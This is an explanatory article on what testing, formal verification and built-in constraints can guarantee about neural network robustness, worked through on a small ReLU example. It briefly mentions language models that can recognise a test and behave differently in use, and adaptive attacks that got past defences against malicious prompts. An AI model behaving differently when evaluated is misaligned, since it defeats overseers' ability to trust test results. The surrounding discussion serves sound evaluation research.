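# Inductive bias, formal verification and sampling: what each can guarantee about the robustness of neural networks

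## What does it mean for a neural network to meet a specification?

A neural network is a mathematical function with parameters, often millions of them, that a computer fits to data during training. It may take an image and return a score for each of a thousand labels, or take the position and speed of an aircraft and return a steering command. The trained network is a long calculation that an engineer can run but cannot read the way a programmer reads code.

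A neural network is robust to the extent that its outputs stay acceptable when its inputs change. Engineers have three broad ways to get assurance of robustness. They can run the network on sampled inputs and count the failures, build or train it so that some failures become impossible or less likely, or prove that it satisfies a stated property. These three kinds of results are easy to confuse, and much of the field's vocabulary serves to distinguish them.

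### Layers, units and a small example

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) describes a network as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers z, by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ, so the next layer receives σ(Wz + b). In this literature, σ is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

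It can be hard to tell from the weights what even a very small network computes. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives two networks, each with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The first has weights of 1, 0 and −1 and computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13 and returns 3.049 for the pair (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). It does not approximate the maximum for negative numbers, although someone who saw only those three results would think it was a slightly inaccurate maximum. Its output weights are all positive and its final constant is 0.07, so its output never falls below 0.07. For (−1, −2) it returns about 1.07, while the larger number is −1.

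A simpler network still will serve to compare methods:

s(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

The network's inputs x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1, so the set of possible inputs is a square. At (0.5, 0.3) both units are active and s = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. At (0.2, 0.6) the second unit receives −0.4 and contributes nothing, so s = 0.8. The claim to check is that s is at most 2.5 everywhere on the square. This is true because the largest value of s is 2, which it reaches all along the edge where x1 = 1. Since we know the answer in advance, we can see how much of it each method recovers.

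### The discovery of adversarial examples

Practitioners usually judge a network by its accuracy on a test set, the examples they held back from training. In 2013 two groups independently showed that this accuracy is a poor guide to how the network performs on inputs chosen to cause errors.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) approaches the problem from computer security. An attacker has a malicious sample, such as a PDF file carrying malware, and wants a classifier to accept it as legitimate. The classifier computes a score g(x) and accepts the file when the score is negative, so the attacker looks for the x with the lowest score within a distance d_max of the original file. The attacker searches by gradient descent, repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that lowers g fastest and returning to the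 permitted region if the step has left it. Because the search can reach regions where the classifier had no training data, an optional extra term pulls it towards known legitimate samples. Biggio and colleagues demonstrated the attack on handwritten digits and PDF malware detection, and reported that an attacker can easily evade such detectors. They argued that ordinary evaluation misses this weakness because it assumes that inputs come from a fixed distribution, whereas an adversary chooses them.

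In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and introduced the term "adversarial example". An adversarial example is an input, usually found by search, that differs slightly from an ordinary one and that the network gets wrong. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and for every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see.

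Their experiments on handwritten digits show that a network can have high test accuracy without being robust to small changes in its input. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units misread 1.64% of the test digits and none of the training digits. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misread every training digit. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors.

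A network can do very well on new digits and still make errors on inputs close to each of them. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that this happens because adversarial inputs occupy low-probability "pockets", too rare to turn up in a test set yet near virtually every test input. They compared these inputs to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number. The comparison cannot hold literally because these networks are continuous functions. If an input's label scores clearly higher than the others, the label stays the same within some ball around that input, though how large the ball is remains an open question.

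Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, drew the stronger conclusion that classifiers with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts". They also pointed out that linear classifiers have the same weakness, so depth alone cannot explain it. A more modest reading is that the test accuracy was correct for digits drawn in the same way as the test digits, but did not measure how the classifiers handle the worst small change to a digit. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on one family of guarantees, note that adversarial perturbations take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance unless they are large.

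### Stating what counts as acceptable

A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Its standard form is

for all x in X, ψ(f(x))

where f is the network, X is a set of inputs and ψ is a condition on the output. The form has hardly changed over the years; *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) still defines verification as deciding whether a property holds for every input in a given set. A single input that breaks the condition, a counterexample, refutes the whole statement. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) has about the smallest possible case: let f(x) = x, let the input lie within 0.1 of 1, and require an output of at least 1. The input 0.99 settles the matter.

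Much of the research concerns local robustness, the property that a classifier's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. X is then a perturbation set, usually all inputs within a distance ε of one image in some chosen norm (a way of measuring distance). In the most common norm, ε limits how much any single pixel may change. The condition ψ is that the original label keeps the highest score. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a sloth that a network labels correctly with over 99% confidence, and a second image, differing by at most 0.0078 at each pixel, that the network labels a race car with the same confidence. The second image is a counterexample to local robustness around the first at ε = 0.0078.

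A functional rule covers a whole region of inputs, and its condition comes from knowledge of the task. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) describes the case of a controller, where X can be the set of valid states of the system and ψ can rule out control actions that engineers know to be unsafe. The best-known example is the set of networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. "s is at most 2.5 on the square" is also a functional rule.

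Local robustness uses the network's own output on a particular image as the standard for its outputs on nearby images. Ten thousand test images therefore give ten thousand separate specifications, none of which covers the space between those neighbourhoods. Local robustness is popular in large part because nobody can write a formula that determines which arrays of pixels show a dog.

Some useful properties compare two outputs, so ψ must apply to a pair. Bollig lists fairness, where two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature must get the same decision, and equivalence, where a small network must agree with a large one on every input in a set. Verification tools mostly reduce such conditions to the sign of a number, and *SoundnessBench* (2024) defines the problem this way. For the example network, the number is 2.5 − s(x), and its smallest value on the square is 0.5. For local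 robustness, it is the margin, which is the predicted class's score minus the next highest score. To prove the specification, a tool must show that the number is positive over all of X.

### Three claims that sound alike

"The network is reliable" can mean at least three things:

1. The average error is low. Over some collection of inputs, the network seldom errs, or errs by little.
2. The failure rate is below p, with stated confidence. If inputs come from a named distribution, the probability of breaking the specification is less than p, and the procedure behind that statement goes wrong in at most, say, 1% of its uses.
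3. No input in the set X fails.

The example network shows how they differ when the bound is slightly too tight. The claim "s is at most 1.999" is false, because it fails along an entire edge of the square. But the average value of s over the square is 2/3, far below the limit. If inputs are uniformly distributed over the square, only about one in 4,000 violates the bound, so the claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% is also true. A test of 1,000 random points would find no violation about 78% of the time.

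The failure rate also depends on both the network and the distribution of its inputs. A system whose inputs all lay on the edge x1 = 1 would break the rule every time. The operational distribution, meaning the distribution of inputs a system will receive in use, may be very different from the one the tester sampled. A universal claim avoids this problem for inputs in X, since it implies a failure rate of zero under every distribution on X, but it does not cover inputs outside X.

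Statistical testing turns test-set accuracy, which is an average, into a claim about the failure rate. Accuracy is "an unbiased estimator of a probability" (*Get Global Guarantees*, 2025), so standard bounds on sampling error apply. A rate can also be proved without sampling. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (2023) defines a property that holds when at least a proportion p of the input region, measured by volume, leads to acceptable outputs, and a proof of this property needs no confidence level. Some researchers consider such a rate the better target anyway. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes robustness to most perturbations as a middle ground between a brittle average case and an overly conservative worst case.

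Adversarial search tests the universal claim but can only refute it, not prove it. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) explain that finding n failing inputs shows that at least n exist, while security needs an assurance that at most n exist. An attack may fail only because it is weak. Kohli and colleagues report that many models that looked robust against weak attacks dropped to essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones.

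Formal verification tries to establish the universal claim, and some architectural constraints establish it by construction. Certified defences, which are classifiers designed to come with a guarantee, establish it for the neighbourhood of each input. Randomized smoothing classifies an input by majority vote over noisy copies of it. Because it estimates the vote by sampling, its guarantee about every nearby input comes with a confidence level. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes formal verification as offering guarantees but scaling badly, and statistical verification as more natural but only probabilistic.

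### Soundness, completeness and certificates

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "holds" when the network violates the specification. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves that the network meets the specification or finds a counterexample.

Neither soundness nor completeness is much use alone. A program that returned "unknown" for every question would be sound. Liu and colleagues require only that a complete solver never return "unknown" and never report a false violation, so a program that returned "holds" for every question would be complete by their definition. In practice, researchers insist on soundness and give up some completeness for speed. For example, a sound but incomplete verifier might prove only that s stays below some number larger than 2.5, which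 would be correct but would leave the true claim unproved.

A certificate is a computed guarantee that no input in a stated set changes the network's answer. For a classifier, it is usually given as a radius around the input. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A network that confidently mislabels an image can have a valid certificate for the wrong label. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a stated radius.

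Suppose a network labels 92 of 100 test images correctly, a verifier certifies 60 of those as robust, and an attack succeeds on 20 others. Certified accuracy is 60% and accuracy under that attack is 72%. The true share of correct and robust predictions lies between the two, because the remaining 12 images have neither a proof nor a successful attack. Each certificate covers every input in the neighbourhood of its image, but the 60% is an average over the test set and has the limits of any test-set average.

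### Preferences built into the learner

Training data alone never determine a function, since any number of functions can fit the same finite set of points. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method favour some functions over others before it sees data. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that a learner without any such preference could not generalise.

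In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) distinguishes two forms of inductive bias. A hard constraint removes functions from the set that the network can represent, whatever the training data. His standard example is the convolutional network, whose filters can cover only small patches of an image and must use the same weights at every position. A soft preference makes some functions more likely but excludes none. For instance, one can fit a high-degree polynomial while penalising the higher powers more heavily. If the data lie on a line, the fit will be a line, but the model can still represent curves.

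The difference between a hard constraint and a soft preference is decisive for guarantees. Any network that, like s, adds up ReLU outputs with non-negative weights cannot return a negative number, so "s is at least 0" holds for every input and would still hold after any retraining that kept that form. The bound of 2.5 depends on the particular weights, so retraining could break it. A penalty on large weights during training would make a low maximum more likely, but someone would still have to check the bound. Wilson thinks hard constraints are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, but he judges them by how well a model predicts new data, and a soft preference can do better by that measure without ruling out any failures.

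### The DeepMind programme of 2019

Kohli and colleagues, then at DeepMind, borrowed the programmer's definition of a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification. They proposed testing efficiently whether a network meets its specifications, training it to meet them, and proving formally that it does. Their proposal is an early statement of the idea that these approaches complement one another.

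The group ran adversarial tests on agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward) and found, within minutes, failures that random testing would have taken days to find or would have missed. Agents that matched human performance on average in a 3D navigation task failed completely on some surprisingly simple mazes. But a search for counterexamples can miss the worst case, so it tends to overestimate how consistent a model is with its specification. For training, the group therefore used bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the layers to compute a guaranteed range for the outputs, and adjusted the weights to shrink the worst violation that range allows. On two standard image collections, this lowered the provable error rate, the highest rate that any adversary could cause. To prove that a network meets a specification, they used mathematical optimisation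 to tighten the same kind of range, a method they describe as sound but incomplete.

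## What can testing establish?

A test run ends with a count of failures. The tester needs a probability argument to get from that count to a claim about untested inputs. The simplest case is a run with no failures.

### The bound from a clean run

Suppose a network fails on a randomly drawn input with some unknown probability p, and a tester draws n inputs independently. The network passes every test with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean run would take surprising luck, so the tester chooses a small number α and rules out every p that gives a clean run a probability below α. The largest p that remains solves (1 − p)^n = α, which gives

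p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), the upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ten thousand clean tests therefore support the claim that the failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000, but no stronger claim. Showing that the rate is at most one in a billion takes about three billion clean tests. If one test fails, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

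The 95% is how often the testing procedure would give a correct bound if it were repeated on new random samples. The probability that this particular network meets its bound is a different quantity, because it also depends on what the tester believed before testing.

On the example network, the claim "s is at most 1.98" fails in a thin strip along the edge x1 = 1. The strip makes up about 0.5% of the square, so a run of 100 uniform samples misses it with probability 0.995^100, or about 0.60. A tester who gets such a clean run may correctly conclude that the violation rate is below 3%, but not that the claim is true. The tester needs about 600 samples for a 95% chance of hitting the strip at least once.

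### Ultra-high reliability

Engineers of safety-critical software did this arithmetic long before anyone applied it to neural networks. The usual requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did not think this excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, that rate gives a probability of about 0.1 that a given system will fail catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

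In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing it would take to establish such a figure. Software does not wear out, and a program is either right or wrong on each input, so the randomness comes from the unpredictable order in which its surroundings supply the inputs. The same is true of a trained network. If the permitted failure probability is 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, the mean time to failure has to be about 10¹⁰ hours, so a test of one copy would take about 1.14 million years, on average, to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years. To stay within the same limit, a controller that handles ten inputs a second can fail on no more than about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵.

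Extrapolating from earlier bug fixes can still require impractically long testing. A "reliability growth model" fits a curve to the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure rate per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bug removals. The curve reached the required rate only after 23 removals, and finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

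Littlewood and Strigini reached the same result by a Bayesian route, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. If an observer with no useful prior belief sees a system run for t hours without failure, the system has an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. Establishing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. A strong and well-founded prior belief would shorten the test, but most of the assurance would then come from that belief. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, though its drafters acknowledge that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

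The calculations above give test times in years because they assume the system runs in real time, but a network on its own can run much faster. A laptop can evaluate s three billion times in a few minutes. Butler and Finelli allowed for this, noting that a system that receives one input a day, but can be tested in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.3 years of testing. They added that someone must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini agreed in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then about the simulator and whatever judges the outputs. They also complained that people cite them for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, when they had never proposed one. The limit depends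 on how many tests a project can run without a failure and how far those tests should be trusted.

### What the bound assumes

The formula 1 − α^(1/n) needs independent draws, from the distribution that the system will meet in use, and a reliable judge of failure.

Test inputs that resemble one another are not independent. Ten thousand video frames from 100 short clips may amount to little more than 100 tests, because the frames within a clip tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, a run with no failures would support a bound of 3% on the share of bad clips, rather than the nominal 0.03%. Reusing a test set also undermines the bound, and is harder to notice. If engineers keep retraining a network until it passes the same 10,000 inputs, they have selected it for passing those inputs, and the formula no longer applies. They need to restart the count with fresh inputs.

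The second assumption is that test inputs follow the same distribution as inputs in use. Suppose a tester samples the example network uniformly over the square, but in use x1 always lies between 0.9 and 1. The claim "s is at most 1.98" then fails on about 10% of inputs instead of 0.5%. In general, if no region is more than c times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most c times the bound from testing. Here c is 20, so 100 clean uniform tests support a bound of only 59%. If some inputs occur in use but never in testing, no finite c exists and the tests provide no evidence about those inputs. Littlewood and Strigini likewise warned that software test cases must be statistically representative of operational use, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability measured in one environment into a figure for another. The system must also behave in use as it did under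 test, which is a real concern with language models that can recognise a test.

A faulty judge is the hardest of these problems to fix with more data. If the judge misses a random half of all failures, the bound doubles, which is tolerable. But if it misses one whole kind of failure, perhaps because the people labelling the images make the same mistake as the network, no number of tests can limit how often that kind occurs. The judge is a comparison between two numbers for a functional rule such as "s is at most 2.5", but it is usually a person for a claim such as "this picture shows a pedestrian". *Science of Safe AI* lists the manual labelling of test data among the weaknesses of testing.

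### Estimating rare failures

Plain sampling is inefficient when failures are rare, because almost every test passes and the tester learns almost nothing from it. Rare-event methods run more tests where failures are likely, then correct the estimated failure rate for this uneven sampling.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, the proposal, and weights each failure by the input's likelihood under the original distribution divided by its likelihood under the proposal. The average weight, counting passes as zero, estimates the original failure rate. On the example network, a tester who suspects the right-hand edge might sample only the strip where x1 lies between 0.9 and 1. Each point there is 20 times as likely as before, so each violation of "s is at most 1.98" counts for one twentieth. About ten of 100 samples violate the claim, so the estimate is 0.10/20, or 0.5%.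 The standard error is about 30% of the estimate, compared with about 140% for 100 uniform samples.

The estimate is right on average only if the proposal can sample every input that could fail. If the tester had sampled only the left half of the square, every sample would have passed, and the estimate would have been zero at any sample size, with no sign of error. If the proposal can sample a failure region but rarely does, most runs give an estimate that is too low, and occasionally a single sample with an enormous weight makes the estimate far too high.

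The tester therefore needs a good guess about where failures lie. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a second network to make that guess. They wanted to estimate the failure rate of agents trained by reinforcement learning, where each experiment places the agent in a starting situation x and records whether it crashes or falls. If f(x) is the true chance of failure from x, the most efficient proposal draws x in proportion to its original probability times √f(x). To sample from this proposal, they drew situations from the original distribution and accepted each one with probability √f(x).

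The true f, the probability that the agent fails in a given situation, is unknown, and the finished agent fails too rarely for testers to learn f from its failures alone. In one of Uesato and colleagues' tasks, an agent trained for 300,000 episodes failed about once in 110,000. They therefore learned f from earlier stages of the same agent's training, when it failed much more often. This assumes that the weaker versions fail in situations related to those in which the final version fails. If the learned f is inaccurate but never too close to zero, the estimate of the failure rate becomes noisier but stays correct on average. If the learned f is zero in situations where the agent can fail, the tester never samples them and misses those failures.

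Importance sampling also copes badly with inputs that have many dimensions, such as images. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, for that reason adapted another method, multilevel splitting. It breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones. The tester needs a score that measures how close each input comes to violating the specification, and proceeds as follows:

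1. Draw N inputs from the chosen distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that a fixed share of them exceeds, say the top 10%, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. The copies spread out over the region above that level.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level, until the level reaches the point of violation. Multiply the shares together.

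For the property "s is at most 1.98", the score is s. About 10% of the square has s above 1.63. Within that region, about 10% has s above 1.96, and within that, about half has s above 1.98. The product 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 gives 0.005, the correct fraction of the square with s above 1.98, and each probability estimated along the way was at least one in ten.

When the specification is true, the levels keep rising indefinitely. For "s is at most 2.5", they would approach 2 and never reach 2.5. Webb and colleagues therefore set a cut-off, the smallest probability of interest, and had the algorithm return zero once its running estimate fell below it. A result of zero can mean either that no violation exists or that violations are rarer than the cut-off. With a cut-off of one in a billion, even a run with no estimation error would return zero for "s is at most 1.999999999", although about one input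 in four billion violates it.

Multilevel splitting can also miss failures that are not especially rare. Suppose extra units added a narrow spike to the example network around the point (−0.5, 0), where s is otherwise zero. Unless one of the first N points landed on the spike, step 2 would discard everything near it, and all later points would lie far to the right. The final estimate would omit the spike, and the output would show no sign of the omission. Splitting works when inputs near a failure already score badly, which can't be confirmed from the samples alone. But any violation it finds is real and refutes the universal claim.

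### RoMA and gRoMA

A third way to estimate the probability of rare failures is to assume a shape for the distribution of scores and compute the probability from its tail. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) does this for a classifier around a single image. It adds random perturbations of at most ε per pixel and, for each altered image, records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong label. A failure is an altered image on which this confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 60%. If the recorded confidences follow a normal distribution, their mean and standard deviation are enough to compute the chance of failure, even if none of the sampled images is a failure.

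In their worked example, 10,000 perturbed copies of an image gave a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 lies about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the method returns a robustness score of 95.91%, or about a 4% chance of failure. (A tester could have found that by counting. The assumption starts to matter when the chance is too small to count.)

The numbers are usually not normally distributed. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, they passed a normality test for fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images. For the rest, Levy and Katz apply a Box-Cox transformation, which raises each number to a fitted power and rescales it, and then test again. If the result still fails, the algorithm returns no score. It completed 82% of runs in one experiment and about 90% in another. The scores differed a lot by category, with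 an estimated chance of failure of 2.9% for cats and 0.6% for trucks.

A normality test can find a departure from normality in the data it has, but it cannot confirm the shape of a tail that no sample has reached, so Levy and Katz go too far when they say that the test guarantees the soundness of the scores. Confidence scores also cannot exceed 1, while a normal curve has no upper limit, so the fit is an approximation at best. For the example network, a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation as s would put the chance of exceeding 2.5 at about 0.16%, when the true chance is zero. The procedure would avoid this error, because s is exactly zero on a quarter of the square, and no power transformation can make so many identical values look normal. The dangerous case is a score that looks normal over a thousand samples but has a heavier tail further out.

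*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extended the method from single images to whole categories by averaging. The researchers took 100 images per category and measured how often a small perturbation left the network's confidence in the label almost unchanged. The average scores ran from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes, though the airplane images all showed one type of airliner. The averages include only images that the network classified correctly before perturbation.

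Levy and colleagues bound the error of the average with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that the mean of independent values strays far from its expectation when the values lie within a known range. They reported a probability below 0.16% in every category that the error exceeds 5 percentage points. But they set the range from the spread of the observed scores, again assuming normality, while a local robustness score can in principle lie anywhere from 0 to 1. With that full range and 100 images, the upper bound on the probability that the average overstates robustness by more than 5 points is 61%. About 600 images per category would bring this bound down to 5%. Even then, a score of 99.91% with a 5-point margin is compatible with a failure rate of about 5%.

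*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes RoMA and gRoMA as a basis for regulation. An authority would set an acceptable failure probability and a set of perturbations, and the developer would use the tools to show compliance without revealing the network's weights. The paper cites a comparison on 300-unit networks for aircraft collision avoidance, in which RoMA came within 1% of exact counts in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. This is decent evidence that RoMA can estimate failure rates of a few per cent. But the paper's case study, an emergency braking system for which it reports no measurements, requires a rate of 10⁻⁹ per operational hour, and a method with an error of just under 1% can't establish a rate that small.

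Levy and Perl suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples a threshold of 10⁻⁹ requires at 99% confidence. For a margin of that size, the inequality requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples, some 500 million times the 4.6 billion required by the zero-failure bound. They acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and that the normality assumption can fail. They also warn that sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic region, in which case the method would certify an unsafe system.

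### Adversarial search

A tester who only wants to refute a universal claim can search directly for the worst input instead of estimating probabilities. Finding a counterexample refutes the claim, but failing to find one does not prove it.

On the example network, whether a gradient search finds a violation depends on where it starts. To test the claim "s is at most 1.98", the search repeatedly moves in the direction that raises s fastest. If it starts at (0.5, 0.3), both units are active and s equals 2·x1, so it moves right until it reaches the edge, where s = 2. This refutes the claim in a few steps, whereas 100 random samples would probably miss the violation. If it starts at (−0.5, 0), both units are inactive and s is zero at every nearby point, so the gradient is zero and the search stops where it began. Such starting points make up a quarter of the square, and a tester who used only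 those would conclude that the network resists attack.

A guided search can find failures much faster than random testing. Uesato and colleagues also used their failure predictor to guide a search. They drew many starting situations, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed. They tested it on a simulated racing car, where hitting a wall counted as a failure, and on a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. For the median of five agents, random testing needed about 1,000 episodes to find a failure in the driving task, while the guided search needed 5. In the humanoid task, random testing needed 110,000 episodes and the guided search needed 33. If an agent fails once in 110,000 episodes, random testing needs about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, which is more than the agent's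 whole training. However, the speed of a guided search is little evidence of how common failures are, because an agent that fails within 33 guided episodes may still fail only once in 110,000 in ordinary use.

Researchers developing defences against adversarial examples have often mistaken a failed search for robustness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven made the gradient useless to the attacker, much as the flat region of s does, for example by using a step that has no derivative or by randomly changing the input. The adversarial examples still existed, and the three researchers broke six of these defences completely and one partially by substituting a smooth approximation for the step or averaging the gradient over the randomness.

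After that, researchers knew to test a defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of how the defence works. Even so, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen more published defences, although their proposers had generally tried to evaluate them adaptively. The same has since happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) got past twelve recent defences against malicious prompts, most of them more than 90% of the time, where the original evaluations had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

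A failed attack is some evidence that a defence is robust. If a competent attacker who knows the defence has spent months trying to break it without success, it is probably harder to break than one that was broken in an afternoon. But this evidence is about what particular attackers achieved with a given amount of effort, and no formula like 3/n turns it into a bound.

### From noise to the worst case

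Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the errors found with random noise and those found by adversarial search are manifestations of the same phenomenon, even though the two tests seem to measure different things.

Take an image that the network classifies correctly, and suppose that the boundary beyond which it errs is flat, at distance d from the image. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The network errs when this number exceeds d. If μ is the error rate under noise and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then μ = Φ(−d/σ), and so

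d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance d to the nearest error is 0.23. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and noise of this strength moves it by about 5.5. The nearest error is about 24 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is, even though 99% of noisy copies cause no error. Nearly all of the noise is in directions that do not matter, so an attacker can cause an error with a much smaller change by making all of it in the direction that does. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' results on handwritten digits, where random noise did no harm but smaller, carefully chosen changes fooled the network every time.

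The formula also shows that lowering the error rate under noise improves the worst case only slowly. Reducing the rate from 1% to one in a billion, which would take billions of tests to confirm, would increase the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.60.

All this depends on the boundary being flat. If the errors lay outside a large sphere centred on the image, the same 1% error rate would put the nearest one at a distance of about 5.7. Measuring the error rate under noise therefore cannot by itself certify the distance to the nearest error for an arbitrary network. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by changing the classifier. Ford and colleagues offer theoretical and empirical evidence that the connection between error rate and distance holds for real image classifiers. They recommend also testing adversarial defences on ordinary image corruptions, with benchmarks such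 as ImageNet-C. If a defence does not change the error rate under noise, there is reason to suspect that it has only defeated the attack used to test it.

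## Which built-in constraints are guarantees, and which are only tendencies?

A hard constraint can make a particular failure impossible, whereas no finite set of tests can rule out every failure over a continuous range of inputs. A soft preference gives no such guarantee, so someone still has to check the trained network.

A hard constraint holds for every setting of the weights, including the random ones a network starts with, so testing an untrained network is a quick way to tell guarantees from tendencies. If the network acquires a property only during training, the property is a tendency, however reliably it appears.

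### Symmetry

In many tasks, some changes to the input should not change the answer. For example, a photograph of a dog still shows a dog if the picture moves slightly to the left. A designer can build in such an invariance by replacing any function f with F, where F(x) is the average of f(g(x)) over all transformations g in a set G. The set must be a group, which means that applying two of its transformations in a row is equivalent to applying one in G, and that each can be undone by one in G. Replacing x with h(x), for any h in G, only reorders the terms in the average, so F does not change.

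The example network s has this form. Its starting unit is f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2), and G contains two transformations, one that leaves x unchanged and one that flips the sign of x2. Summing f over both gives s(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), so s(x1, x2) always equals s(x1, −x2). This symmetry survives retraining as long as the second unit copies the first unit's weights with the sign on x2 reversed. If training can adjust the two units' weights independently, the symmetry is no longer guaranteed.

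Averaging over two transformations takes little computation, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels can shift in 50,176 ways if it wraps around at the edges. Convolutional networks get the same result by sharing weights. A convolutional layer applies one small filter at every position, so when the image shifts, the map of filter responses shifts with it (equivariance). Summing each map over all positions then gives a total that does not depend on where the responses are. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) uses this argument to prove that a convolutional network that computes every layer at every position is fully invariant to shifts, even for images unlike its training data.

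### Monotonicity

A function is monotone in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. A lender might require, for instance, that a higher income never reduces an applicant's credit score. Non-negative weights are enough to guarantee this in a ReLU network. Raising the input cannot lower what any unit in the first layer receives, and a larger input to ReLU never gives a smaller output, so no unit's output falls. The same reasoning applies at every later layer. To keep a weight non-negative during training, the optimiser can adjust an unrestricted number while the network uses its absolute value as the weight. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes this construction.

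In the example network, x1 has a weight of 1 in both units and both output weights are 1, so s is monotone in x1. The weights on x2 are 1 and −1, so they don't guarantee that s is monotone in x2. With x1 fixed at 0.2, s falls from 0.8 to 0.4 as x2 rises from −0.6 to 0, then rises back to 0.8 as x2 reaches 0.6.

Monotonicity does most of the work of proving that s is at most 2.5. The largest value must lie on the edge x1 = 1, where both units are active and s = (1 + x2) + (1 − x2) = 2. One calculation on one edge has settled the claim for the whole square. But suppose retraining doubled the weight on x1 in the first unit. The network would still be monotone in x1, while its value along that edge would be 3. (A network without sign constraints can turn out to be monotone too, though a verifier would have to establish that for its particular weights.)

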